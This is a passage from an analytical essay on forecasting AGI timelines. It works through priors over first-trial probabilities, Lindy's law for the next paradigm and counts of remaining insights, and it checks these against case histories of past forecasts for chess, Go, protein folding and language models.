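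The choice of first-trial probability is therefore the main issue, and Davidson acknowledged that his evidence for it was weak. He looked at four reference classes, sets of past cases that might resemble AGI. The one he found most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His eleven examples of success took a median of 75 years. After allowing for fields that failed, which this list leaves out, he gave a new field a 25% chance of reaching a central aim within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50, and he thought anything below 1/3000 hard to defend. Notable mathematical conjectures, his best-documented class, suggested about 1/170, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest an upper limit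 of 1/130. He also reasoned that scientists in 2020 were working on about ten potentially transformative technologies. If each had a high chance of success every year, the world would see far more such technologies than it does, which suggested an upper limit of 1/100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) is a helpful introduction to the method, but it mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. His figure was 1/300, or 0.33%, and 4% was the resulting probability of AGI by 2036.

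The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's 2020 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% if the trials began in 1956 and 4.8% if they began in 2000. People have tried to automate their work since antiquity, and starting the trials in 5000 BC lowers the chance to 0.22% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted for about 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

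The definition of a trial affects the forecast more. A trial can be a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done, instead of a year. Davidson set the success rate so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it would with yearly trials. He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contains more trials and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far, the chance rises to 15%.

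Part of that last increase came from Davidson giving half the weight to a late start, on the theory that nobody could seriously attempt AGI until they could afford about as much computation as a brain uses. His highest central estimate therefore relies on a comparison with the brain, which the method was meant to avoid.

The version based on computation has also dated quickly. Davidson's cautious scenario assumed that by 2036 the largest training run would cost $100 million and computation would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. Together these imply a training run with about 3.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3. At the past decade's fourfold annual growth, developers would have reached that level in under six years. A forecaster who counts trials this way would now have to say that the cautious scenario's trials have already failed, and that many more will follow before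 2036.

Davidson gave roughly equal weight to the three kinds of trial and a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that this chance would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. If AGI then arrived by 2036, the surprise would be 4.4 bits.

The weakest assumption is that the only relevant fact about a failed year is that it failed. The person in isolation would record 1957 and 2025 identically, although AI could do almost nothing in 1957 and could write working software in 2025. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI could do, intending his estimate as a starting point that other evidence could revise. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the day were far from AGI. It probably makes them too low now. He also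 proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for later work, so nobody can yet say whether such forecasts are calibrated.

### Nine years since the transformer

Many people who doubt that AGI is near say that it needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants this and asks how long a new paradigm would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

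The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that *t* years have passed since the last paradigm and *s* years remain until the next. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between them, the elapsed share *t*/(*t* + *s*) is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Waiting longer than *s* years means that this share is smaller than it would be with a wait of exactly *s*, so

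P(wait longer than *s*) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The median wait is *t*, and there is a 25% chance that the wait will be *t*/3 or less. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Nine years later, the law gives a median wait of nine more years for a comparable advance, and a 25% chance of one within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He points out that people who expect language models to become AGI without a new paradigm often also think it will take three to five years.

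His essay lists other landmarks, and the same formula gives a date for each:

| Last comparable advance | Years since | One chance in four within | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
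| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

The forecast depends on how big an advance AGI needs, which the law can't determine. The forecast is nine years for a sceptic who thinks researchers took a wrong turn with the transformer, and 59 years for one who thinks the problem goes back to layered networks.

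The next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. Lindy's law gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer will arrive within three years. If only half of such advances would supply what AGI lacks, the chance that the next one arrives in that time and is the right one is 12.5%. The chance of getting everything AGI lacks in that time would be lower still if AGI needs two such advances.

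Davidson's earlier criticism of this style of reasoning applies to Lindy's law, which is close to Laplace's rule applied to a long record. His example was that it would be wrong to expect a month-old building to come down after another month, because most buildings last much longer. The rule works reasonably well only when something has already lasted far longer than people first expected.

Davidson's correction lengthens the forecast wait considerably. Alexander lists six landmarks in about seventy years, or roughly one every twelve years. With a first-trial probability of 1/12 and nine years of failure, the median wait is 20 years instead of nine, and the 25th percentile is nearly seven years instead of three. Davidson also considered half a virtual success plausible. Applying that to Lindy's law, without the first correction, gives a median of 27 years and a 25th percentile of seven.

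Alexander instead treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Even if the easiest discoveries are gone, fields usually add researchers as they grow, which he thinks keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has added researchers unusually fast and may soon add AI systems that do research. The gaps between advances in his list give him some support, since they shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two. But recent advances are easier to remember, and step-by-step reasoning was probably not as large a change as deep learning. If a list includes more small advances near the end, its gaps will shrink even if large advances come at a constant pace.

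Lindy's law also gives no warning that a breakthrough is near. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have put the median date for the next advance at 2051 and the chance of one within a year at about 2%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes its arrival a surprise of 5.4 bits. A forecaster who applied the law every year between two advances would be calibrated overall, because the early forecasts of the wait would be too short and the later ones too long. But the predicted wait would always be longest just before the breakthrough.

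It usually takes time to recognize a breakthrough, and more time for it to have much effect. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on it. Adding five years to Alexander's figures would move the median from nine years to 14 and the 25th percentile from three to eight. He expects a much shorter delay next time, because developers spent most of those five years building larger models, and the computing power now exists. That seems right for a method that runs well on existing chips. But his list also puts training on human feedback, a separate invention, in the same five years, so the delay was not only due to a lack of money and hardware.

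The delay in recognition also makes the present harder to interpret. Nobody has recognized a new paradigm in the nine years since the transformer, but if recognition takes five years, someone may already have published the transformer's successor in about the last five.

Alexander's other argument is in tension with Lindy's law. He says that the leading companies won't risk much on new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then progress to resume. But if hardly anyone is searching seriously now, the nine years that have passed are poor evidence of how hard the search is. The wait would be a few months if one of the existing proposals works, and could be very long if none does.

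### Counting the insights still to find

A forecaster can count past advances and estimate how many remain, instead of measuring the time since the last one. The Median Group, a small research group, published an interactive model of this kind in 2018, with a list of major technical insights from the history of AI. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design for handling sequences such as speech and text. The group fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945. The user estimates what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates when they will find the rest.

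If researchers have found *N* insights and these make up a share *f* of the total, the total is *N*/*f* and the number remaining is

*N*/*f* − *N* = *N*(1 − *f*)/*f*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers found 40 insights in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, or about one every two years. If the pace continues, the remaining time depends on *f* as follows:

| Share already found | Insights remaining | Years remaining | Date |
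|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 4 | 2030 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 2035 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 2046 |
| 50% | 40 | 81 | 2107 |
| 20% | 160 | 324 | 2350 |

The number 40 does not affect the dates. If *N* insights, a fraction *f* of the total needed, were found at a constant pace over *T* years, finding the rest takes *T*(1 − *f*)/*f* years, which does not depend on *N*. A historian who dismissed half the listed insights as trivial but kept the same *f* would halve both the number remaining and the pace, and get the same date. The list affects the forecast only as evidence of whether the pace was constant.

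Lindy's law is also a special case of the formula. A forecaster who knows nothing about *f* might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of waiting more than *s* years is then *T*/(*T* + *s*), which is Alexander's rule with *T* measured from 1945. The median wait is another 81 years. Counting insights improves on counting years only if the forecaster knows something about the share already found.

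The published forecast was much more pessimistic than that. According to Epoch AI's review, the model puts the chance of AGI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. If discoveries come at a constant pace, 15% by 2100 implies roughly a 15% chance that researchers had already found more than half of what they need. The list of discoveries can't justify this figure, because it includes only discoveries already made. Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, giving this one 3%, Davidson's 28% and Cotra's 50%.

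Epoch AI says its key assumption is that insights arrive at a constant pace. This is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if a larger field finds them faster. A deeper problem is that *f* may have no single value. If AGI can work in several ways, each way requires its own list of insights, and AGI will arrive when researchers complete any one of the lists. They could have 90% of the insights on one list and 20% of those on another without knowing which is which. There may be many such lists if the machine need not resemble a brain.

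It is also unclear whether progress comes in countable units. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the steady fall in the computation needed for a given result to many small changes, and only a minor part to breakthroughs like the transformer. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that, once AGI exists, people will look back and be unable to find any key insights. It gives the example of the film shows at a computer graphics conference in the 1980s and 1990s, where each year's films included something important that the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. Viewers could easily name what had been added, but would have struggled to say how many things were still missing.

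### Does AGI need a new paradigm?

The people who expect a new paradigm disagree about how different it must be. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Under Alexander's waiting-time model, LeCun's position suggests a wait of about nine years and Marcus's perhaps sixteen, though neither derived a date this way.

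Steven Byrnes, who studies AGI that would learn as a brain does, argues that training a system to imitate people will not produce one that can keep learning indefinitely by itself, and he doubts that further training can convert a language model into such a system. People learn throughout their lives, while developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. The model can use new information in a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights. If Byrnes is right, the missing paradigm would make AI more like the human mind, and the brain would become a better guide to what remains to be built.

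One reply is that developers now also reward models for correct solutions, which lets the models find methods that no person demonstrated. This weakens the claim that language models can only copy, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, because the learning still stops when the developer fixes the weights. Another reply is that companies could build models that keep learning but have had little commercial reason to. A company that releases a new model every few months gains little from letting the old one learn, and every customer would need a separate copy. Neither side can settle this by argument, but a language model that learned a new job over several months, as an employee does, would be strong evidence against Byrnes.

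Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new paradigm. Alexander lists step-by-step reasoning among the landmarks in the development of modern language models. A sceptic could call it the new paradigm that earlier models needed, while an enthusiast could call it an improvement to the old one. They would be describing the same systems, but when applying Lindy's law they would date the start of the current paradigm seven years apart.

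The main argument that current methods will suffice is that they have kept improving with scale. Alexander thinks extending this trend is the best way to forecast AI even if language models eventually stall, because a new paradigm would probably take over where they stopped. Genewein and colleagues are less committed. They write that rapid growth might continue at least until the end of the decade, multiplying effective compute by about a thousand, but that the current paradigm may also reach its natural limits by then. They discuss paradigm shifts mainly as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. They warn that when growth is this fast, slight uncertainty about its rate makes the outcome extremely uncertain, so a median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

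A forecaster can combine the possibility that current methods are enough for AGI with the possibility that they are not. Suppose current methods have a 50% chance of being enough and, if they are, a 60% chance of producing AGI within ten years. This case contributes 30 percentage points. If they are not enough, suppose AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, the next such advance has a 50% chance of being the right one, and developers need two years to exploit it. The advance must then arrive within eight years, which has a probability of 8/17 under Lindy's law. This case contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 8/17, or about 12 percentage points, for a total of about 42%.

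Replacing Lindy's law with the version that uses a first-trial probability of 1/12 lowers the total only to 37%. Keeping Lindy's law but reducing the chance that current methods are enough from 50% to 20% lowers it to 31%. On these assumptions, the forecaster's opinion of language models affects the total more than the choice between the two waiting-time formulas, and the forecaster cannot form that opinion by counting years or insights.

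## Case histories of past breakthroughs

A formula for waiting times treats all breakthroughs alike. A few case histories show what informed people expected before each breakthrough and how the method that succeeded compared with human thinking. Some of their forecasts were wrong by decades, and a few were accurate to within a year.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so it took four times as long as Simon allowed. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ray Kurzweil forecast that this would happen in 1998.

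Kurzweil had far better evidence than Simon, who had no record of progress to extend because the programs of 1957 could barely play. By the late 1980s the best programs had been gaining roughly 45 Elo points a year, while the best people hardly improved, and Kurzweil extended the trend until it crossed the human level. The Elo scale rates players by their results, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The programs' progress was unusually steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best programs' ratings equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years.

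Chess programs succeeded through search, a method most early researchers had not wanted. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, recalls in *Cracking Go* (2007) that many of them came from psychology or AI and believed a program should imitate human thinking by examining only the sequences of moves a person would find meaningful. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reports that programs soon proved unable to learn and apply enough strategy this way. Programmers turned instead to search, in which the computer lists the possible moves, the replies, and the replies to those, then scores the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Many AI researchers thought this was cheating, or at least beside the point, but Kurzweil's forecast required only that the rate of improvement continue, whoever was right about the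 method.

Better hardware explains only part of the progress, even in chess. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary PC. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* reports that the blogger's own PC searched 4.5 million positions a second that year, about a fortieth of Deep Blue's speed.

A year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, there was already good evidence that it might. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996, but the machine had won a game, and IBM was preparing a faster one. The result was still uncertain, but a forecaster who gave Deep Blue less than a one in five chance would have been ignoring both the 1996 match and the trend toward stronger chess computers.

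### Go

Go looked much harder than chess. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of possible moves at about 40 in a typical chess position and more than 250 in Go, where a game also lasts several times as long. There was no simple formula for scoring a Go position either, because the value of a stone depends on all the others. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, thought that a program would have to play "like a person". He expected the work to teach researchers more about human-like thinking than chess had. ChessBase's *Forget chess* quoted him and disagreed, predicting that number-crunching would succeed first, as it had in chess.

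Hsu agreed with ChessBase, writing in 2007 that a world-champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years using much the same brute force as Deep Blue. He guessed that searching a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough (quoted in insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?*, 2007). A Go machine did reach that level within ten years, but it used a different method.

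By then, Go programs had begun to improve quickly with a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. A program using it plays many random games from a position, counts how often each candidate move leads to a win, and then spends more time on the moves that are doing well. It needs no judgement about what a good position looks like. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and forecast that they would surpass the best human players in four years. Progress then slowed. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone could beat a top professional only with a four-stone handicap, a level that Schaeffer and colleagues likened to a very strong amateur. They still expected programs to match the grand masters "eventually". Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, told Wired that year that it might take ten years, but that he did not like making predictions.

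AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that experts had thought such a breakthrough was at least ten years away. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Fotland called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

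The essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published by the Future of Life Institute, treats AlphaGo as less of a surprise. It notes that other teams' programs were already improving through deep learning, and suggests that AlphaGo may have been only a few years ahead of the trend. Most people estimated that trend from programs written by small teams on modest computers, whereas DeepMind had over a dozen leading researchers and a large computing cluster.

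DeepMind's own technical paper, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), gives enough data to roughly separate the effects of method and hardware. AlphaGo rated about 2,200 with one graphics processor, about 2,900 with eight, and nearly 3,200 with 280 spread over many machines. Crazy Stone rated about 1,900. So AlphaGo led by some 250 points on the smallest setup, and extra hardware supplied most of its final lead of about 1,250. But when the researchers switched off the neural networks and kept the eight processors, the rating dropped to about 1,450. The older method could not have used the hardware nearly as well, so the gain from computation depended on the method, as it had with the chess programs of 1995.

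DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, is the better evidence for method. It learned entirely from games against itself, starting with random play. World Economic Forum (2017) explains that it combined the original's two networks into one, which made training much simpler. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, against 48 for the version that beat Lee, and became far stronger than any person. It needed less hardware only for play, and DeepMind used an enormous amount of computation to train it.

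AlphaGo's networks learned from expert games to pick out promising moves and judge positions without searching ahead, which is closer to a strong player's intuition than anything in Deep Blue. Fan Hui told Scientific American that, had he not known, he might have taken AlphaGo for a strange but very strong human player. Fotland was therefore partly right. But AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and played better, so the resemblance did not come from copying people. A forecaster who expected strong Go programs only after a theory of human intuition would have predicted them too late.

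In early 2015, a year before Lee's defeat, the best clue was research on deep networks published about three months earlier. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, two teams had independently trained such networks to choose Go moves in 2014. One team, which included DeepMind researchers, reported that its network beat an established program in 97% of games without searching ahead. Coulom had made his estimate before either result came out. Adding search to such a network was an obvious next step, so by early 2015 ten years was too long for a central estimate.

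### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent half a century trying to calculate the shape from the sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

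Precise forecasts are scarcer for protein structure prediction than for chess or Go. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92 in November 2020, the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said that it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. He was recalling other people's opinions after the event, which is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand.

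On the contest's hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold entered, and 87 in 2020. An observer at the end of 2019 who expected the latest gain to repeat would have predicted a score in the high seventies for 2020, which was ten points too low, and near-laboratory accuracy in about 2022. But that forecast would have relied on a single jump. Anyone who used the average pace of the previous decade would have expected to wait much longer.

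AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out. It also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together across species probably touch. This resembles neither human thinking nor the physical process of folding, which many researchers had tried to simulate. Nobody can look at a long sequence and see its shape, so forecasters could estimate the date of this breakthrough from the progress of earlier programs but not from the human mind.

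### General-purpose language models

Alan Turing made the oldest forecast about machine conversation in 1950, when he predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in such a test took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. Turing's date was about twenty years too early, though the exact gap depends on when an earlier model would have passed.

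Experts asked to forecast over shorter periods did not do obviously better. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, recalls asking a panel of leading researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist chose Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs got 50–60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80–90% within two years. The forecast seems to have held, but only just. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, around the deadline, and researchers reported about 90% that summer.

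Yann LeCun made a similarly risky prediction in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. Language models were answering that question correctly within about a year. LeCun had chosen the example because he thought they would get it wrong, though their correct answers may not show that they understand tables. Forecasters in organised contests of the period also underestimated these models, especially in mathematics.

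The method was to train one large transformer on a great deal of text, then use it for many different tasks. GPT-2, released in 2019, could attempt translation and summaries without special training, but mostly did them badly. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, fitted formulas that link a model's training error to its size, data and computation. GPT-3 followed in May with more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. An informed reader could have used the formulas to predict that GPT-3 would be better at guessing the next word, but not which skills would come with that, or that it would pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

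ChatGPT was less of a technical surprise. By November 2021, a year before its release, programmers could already use GPT-3, and OpenAI was training versions of it on human feedback. Almost everyone, including people at OpenAI, failed to foresee how many members of the public would want to talk to it.

### Predictions of success that failed

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting proposed that ten people could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found this prediction very wrong, but surprisingly good given what people knew at the time. The organisers included some of the people who knew most about computers, they had broken the problem into parts, and they understood that exhaustive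 search was inefficient.

That verdict is a little harsh, given the proposal's wording. Simon and Allen Newell brought a program to Dartmouth that proved theorems in logic, and a generous judge could call this a significant advance on one of the problems. But the organisers clearly expected much more from a few years' work than they got. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers used human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty, a mistake that bears directly on forecasts of AI unlike the human mind. Computers could already do arithmetic that only highly skilled people could manage, so it seemed natural that parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, would be easier.

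In 1957, along with his prediction about chess, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. By 1985 that had not happened, and no machine could even reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

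In a combative 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were fooling themselves. He described a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that it would continue. He also argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of language, that people recognise objects through unconscious processes, and that people and computers work in very different ways. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially since Dreyfus had no background in AI. They also think researchers in 1965 had decent reasons to ignore him.

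Dreyfus was right about the methods of his day, but he mistook their limits for the limits of digital computers. He concluded that researchers could not yet work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital machines. Two years later he lost a game of chess to a program. Computers did differ from people, but he could not predict from that difference what computers would be able to do, because researchers could find methods that people don't use.

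In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues draw a similar prediction from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a computer following rules would not truly understand language. If he was right, a machine built from brain-like components should be more likely to pass Turing's test than an ordinary computer. Armstrong and colleagues said it was too early to judge. GPT-4 runs on ordinary digital hardware, so the evidence now goes against the prediction, though not against Searle's view of understanding.

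Forecasts of fully self-driving cars are the best recent example of optimism. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience them within five years. In 2015 Elon Musk expected complete autonomy at Tesla in about two years, and in 2019 he forecast more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities and Tesla had a small service in Austin with its own staff on board, but nobody could yet buy a car that would drive itself anywhere in any weather.

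Brin's forecast was about three years too early if one suburb counts, and much further off if "ordinary people" means most people. The early demonstrations were genuine, but a car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest. A Go program could lose a game without hurting anyone, and it never had to handle unexpected events such as a burst water main. Progress in the physical world, where rare mistakes can do serious harm, has been slower than the demonstrations suggested.

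### Can anyone time an invention?

Yudkowsky thinks people can seldom confidently predict when a major invention will arrive more than a year or two ahead, and that many fail even then. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he ran one in Chicago.

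Part of his explanation is that an invention arrives when the best-informed team is ready, and everyone else knows less than that team. The other part is that people judge how far away something is by how hard it feels with their present tools, although the tools keep improving. He suggests that one graduate student can do in a week with neural networks roughly what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. Both parts fit the case of Go, since DeepMind began working on AlphaGo in about 2014, and Coulom knew from long experience how hard each extra stone of strength had been to gain.

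The historical examples are weaker than they look. Wright told the story in a 1908 speech as a joke at his own expense, and he had made the remark after a discouraging season with gliders. Fermi's 90% comes from Leo Szilard's memory of a conversation in which Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. By that estimate, Fermi's later success was a surprise of 3.3 bits, which is unlucky but not a serious forecasting error. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after reading Rutherford's remark, so at least one physicist took the possibility seriously years ahead.

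Treating each date as a median and the hazard rate as constant puts the dated forecasts on one scale. A ten-year forecast then means a 50% chance of the breakthrough within ten years and 75% within twenty. The last column below gives the surprise, in bits, of an error at least as large as the actual one and in the same direction. A forecast with exactly the right date would get 1 bit.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast date | Happened | Surprise |
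|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, chess | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Kurzweil, chess | 1990 | 1998 | 1997 | 1.1 |
| Hut, Go | 1997 | 2097 | 2016 | 3.0 |
| Hsu, Go | 2007 | 2017 | 2016 | 1.1 |
| Yamashita, Go | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 | 1.3 |
| Coulom, Go | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | 2.9 |
| Turing, conversation | 1950 | 2000 | about 2024 | 1.5 |
| Wright, flight | 1901 | 1951 | 1903 | 5.2 |

Hut's forecast of a hundred years looks much worse than Coulom's of ten, but the two score almost the same because in both cases the Go milestone came after about a fifth of the predicted wait. The calculation is generous to every forecaster, since it treats "fifty years" as implying a 3% chance of success in the next two. A person who says "fifty years" probably doesn't mean that, and someone who meant zero should score much worse. Even so, most of these misses would look ordinary if the forecasters had spread their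 probability sensibly around their dates.

The table also has three forecasts, made five to nine years ahead, that were off by a year or less, so Yudkowsky's rule is too strong. Kurzweil and Yamashita had a measured quantity that had risen for years, a known endpoint, and many teams working on the same problem. Forecasts for large projects with a known method can be as accurate. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project planned for it to take fifteen years, and they announced its completion in 2003. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where hard work and resources will reliably solve the problem, from "insight", where somebody needs an unexpected idea, and they think grind is much easier to predict. They regard whole brain emulation as one of the few routes to AI for which anyone has argued convincingly that grind would be enough.

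The breakthrough in Go needed an insight, but Yamashita and Hsu came close to predicting its date without having that insight. Extrapolating a steady trend can account for future insights, provided that past insights have come often enough to keep the trend steady. This is encouraging for forecasts of a particular skill, but it helps less with AGI, because people disagree about how to measure progress towards it and what would count as reaching it.

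### Why famous cases mislead

People remember surprises, so a reader who knows about AI from its famous moments has heard of AlphaGo but probably not of the many years in which chess programs got slightly better, as expected. If the dull cases were as well known, advances would look much less surprising on average. Forecasters are also remembered selectively. When Armstrong announced the 2014 paper online, a reader objected that it included Dreyfus only because he had turned out to be right, which would make outsiders look wiser than they are. The reply was that the Dartmouth proposal was just as famous for being wrong. That is fair, but it means only that the paper sampled both extremes.

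The same caution applies to people whose extrapolations succeeded. When Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, 42% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", even with two years' grace. They consider this impressive for such specific claims, but it is far below Kurzweil's own assessments, in one of which he gave himself 102 out of 108. It also suggests that his chess forecast was one of his better ones. Other extrapolations have been absurd. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. History contains precedents for both optimists and sceptics, and Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future often depend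 on which view of technological history a person already holds.

In hindsight, the neural networks of 2014 look like a clear warning of AlphaGo because AlphaGo used them. Researchers had been trying neural networks on Go since at least the early 1990s, with further attempts in 2002 and 2003, and none of those led to a strong program. Someone who had predicted a breakthrough each time would have been wrong for twenty years before being right. There was a better reason to pay attention in 2014, since deep networks had recently transformed image recognition, but some experienced people thought progress would come from more random games and a little more knowledge of Go.

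## Collected predictions and surveys of AI researchers

A fairer sample would include forgotten predictions as well as the famous ones. Researchers have tried to get one by collecting every dated prediction they could find in print and by sending the same questions to thousands of specialists.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two colleagues had gathered from publications going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with human-level abilities, which Armstrong and Sotala reduced to a single median year for each prediction. They used these dates to test two old jokes about the field. The first is that people always predict AI will arrive just before they die, which the data did not support. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common prediction.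 They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of laymen and from older predictions that had already failed.

The comparison of experts with laymen turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet does not record who was an expert. It records how each person reached the prediction, under eight headings such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions had the "expert authority" label and 33 did not, which are exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. But the label seems to mean that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a layman, while a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were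 in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, and outsiders were the least. The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than laymen, but neither it nor this difference in optimism shows that they know more.

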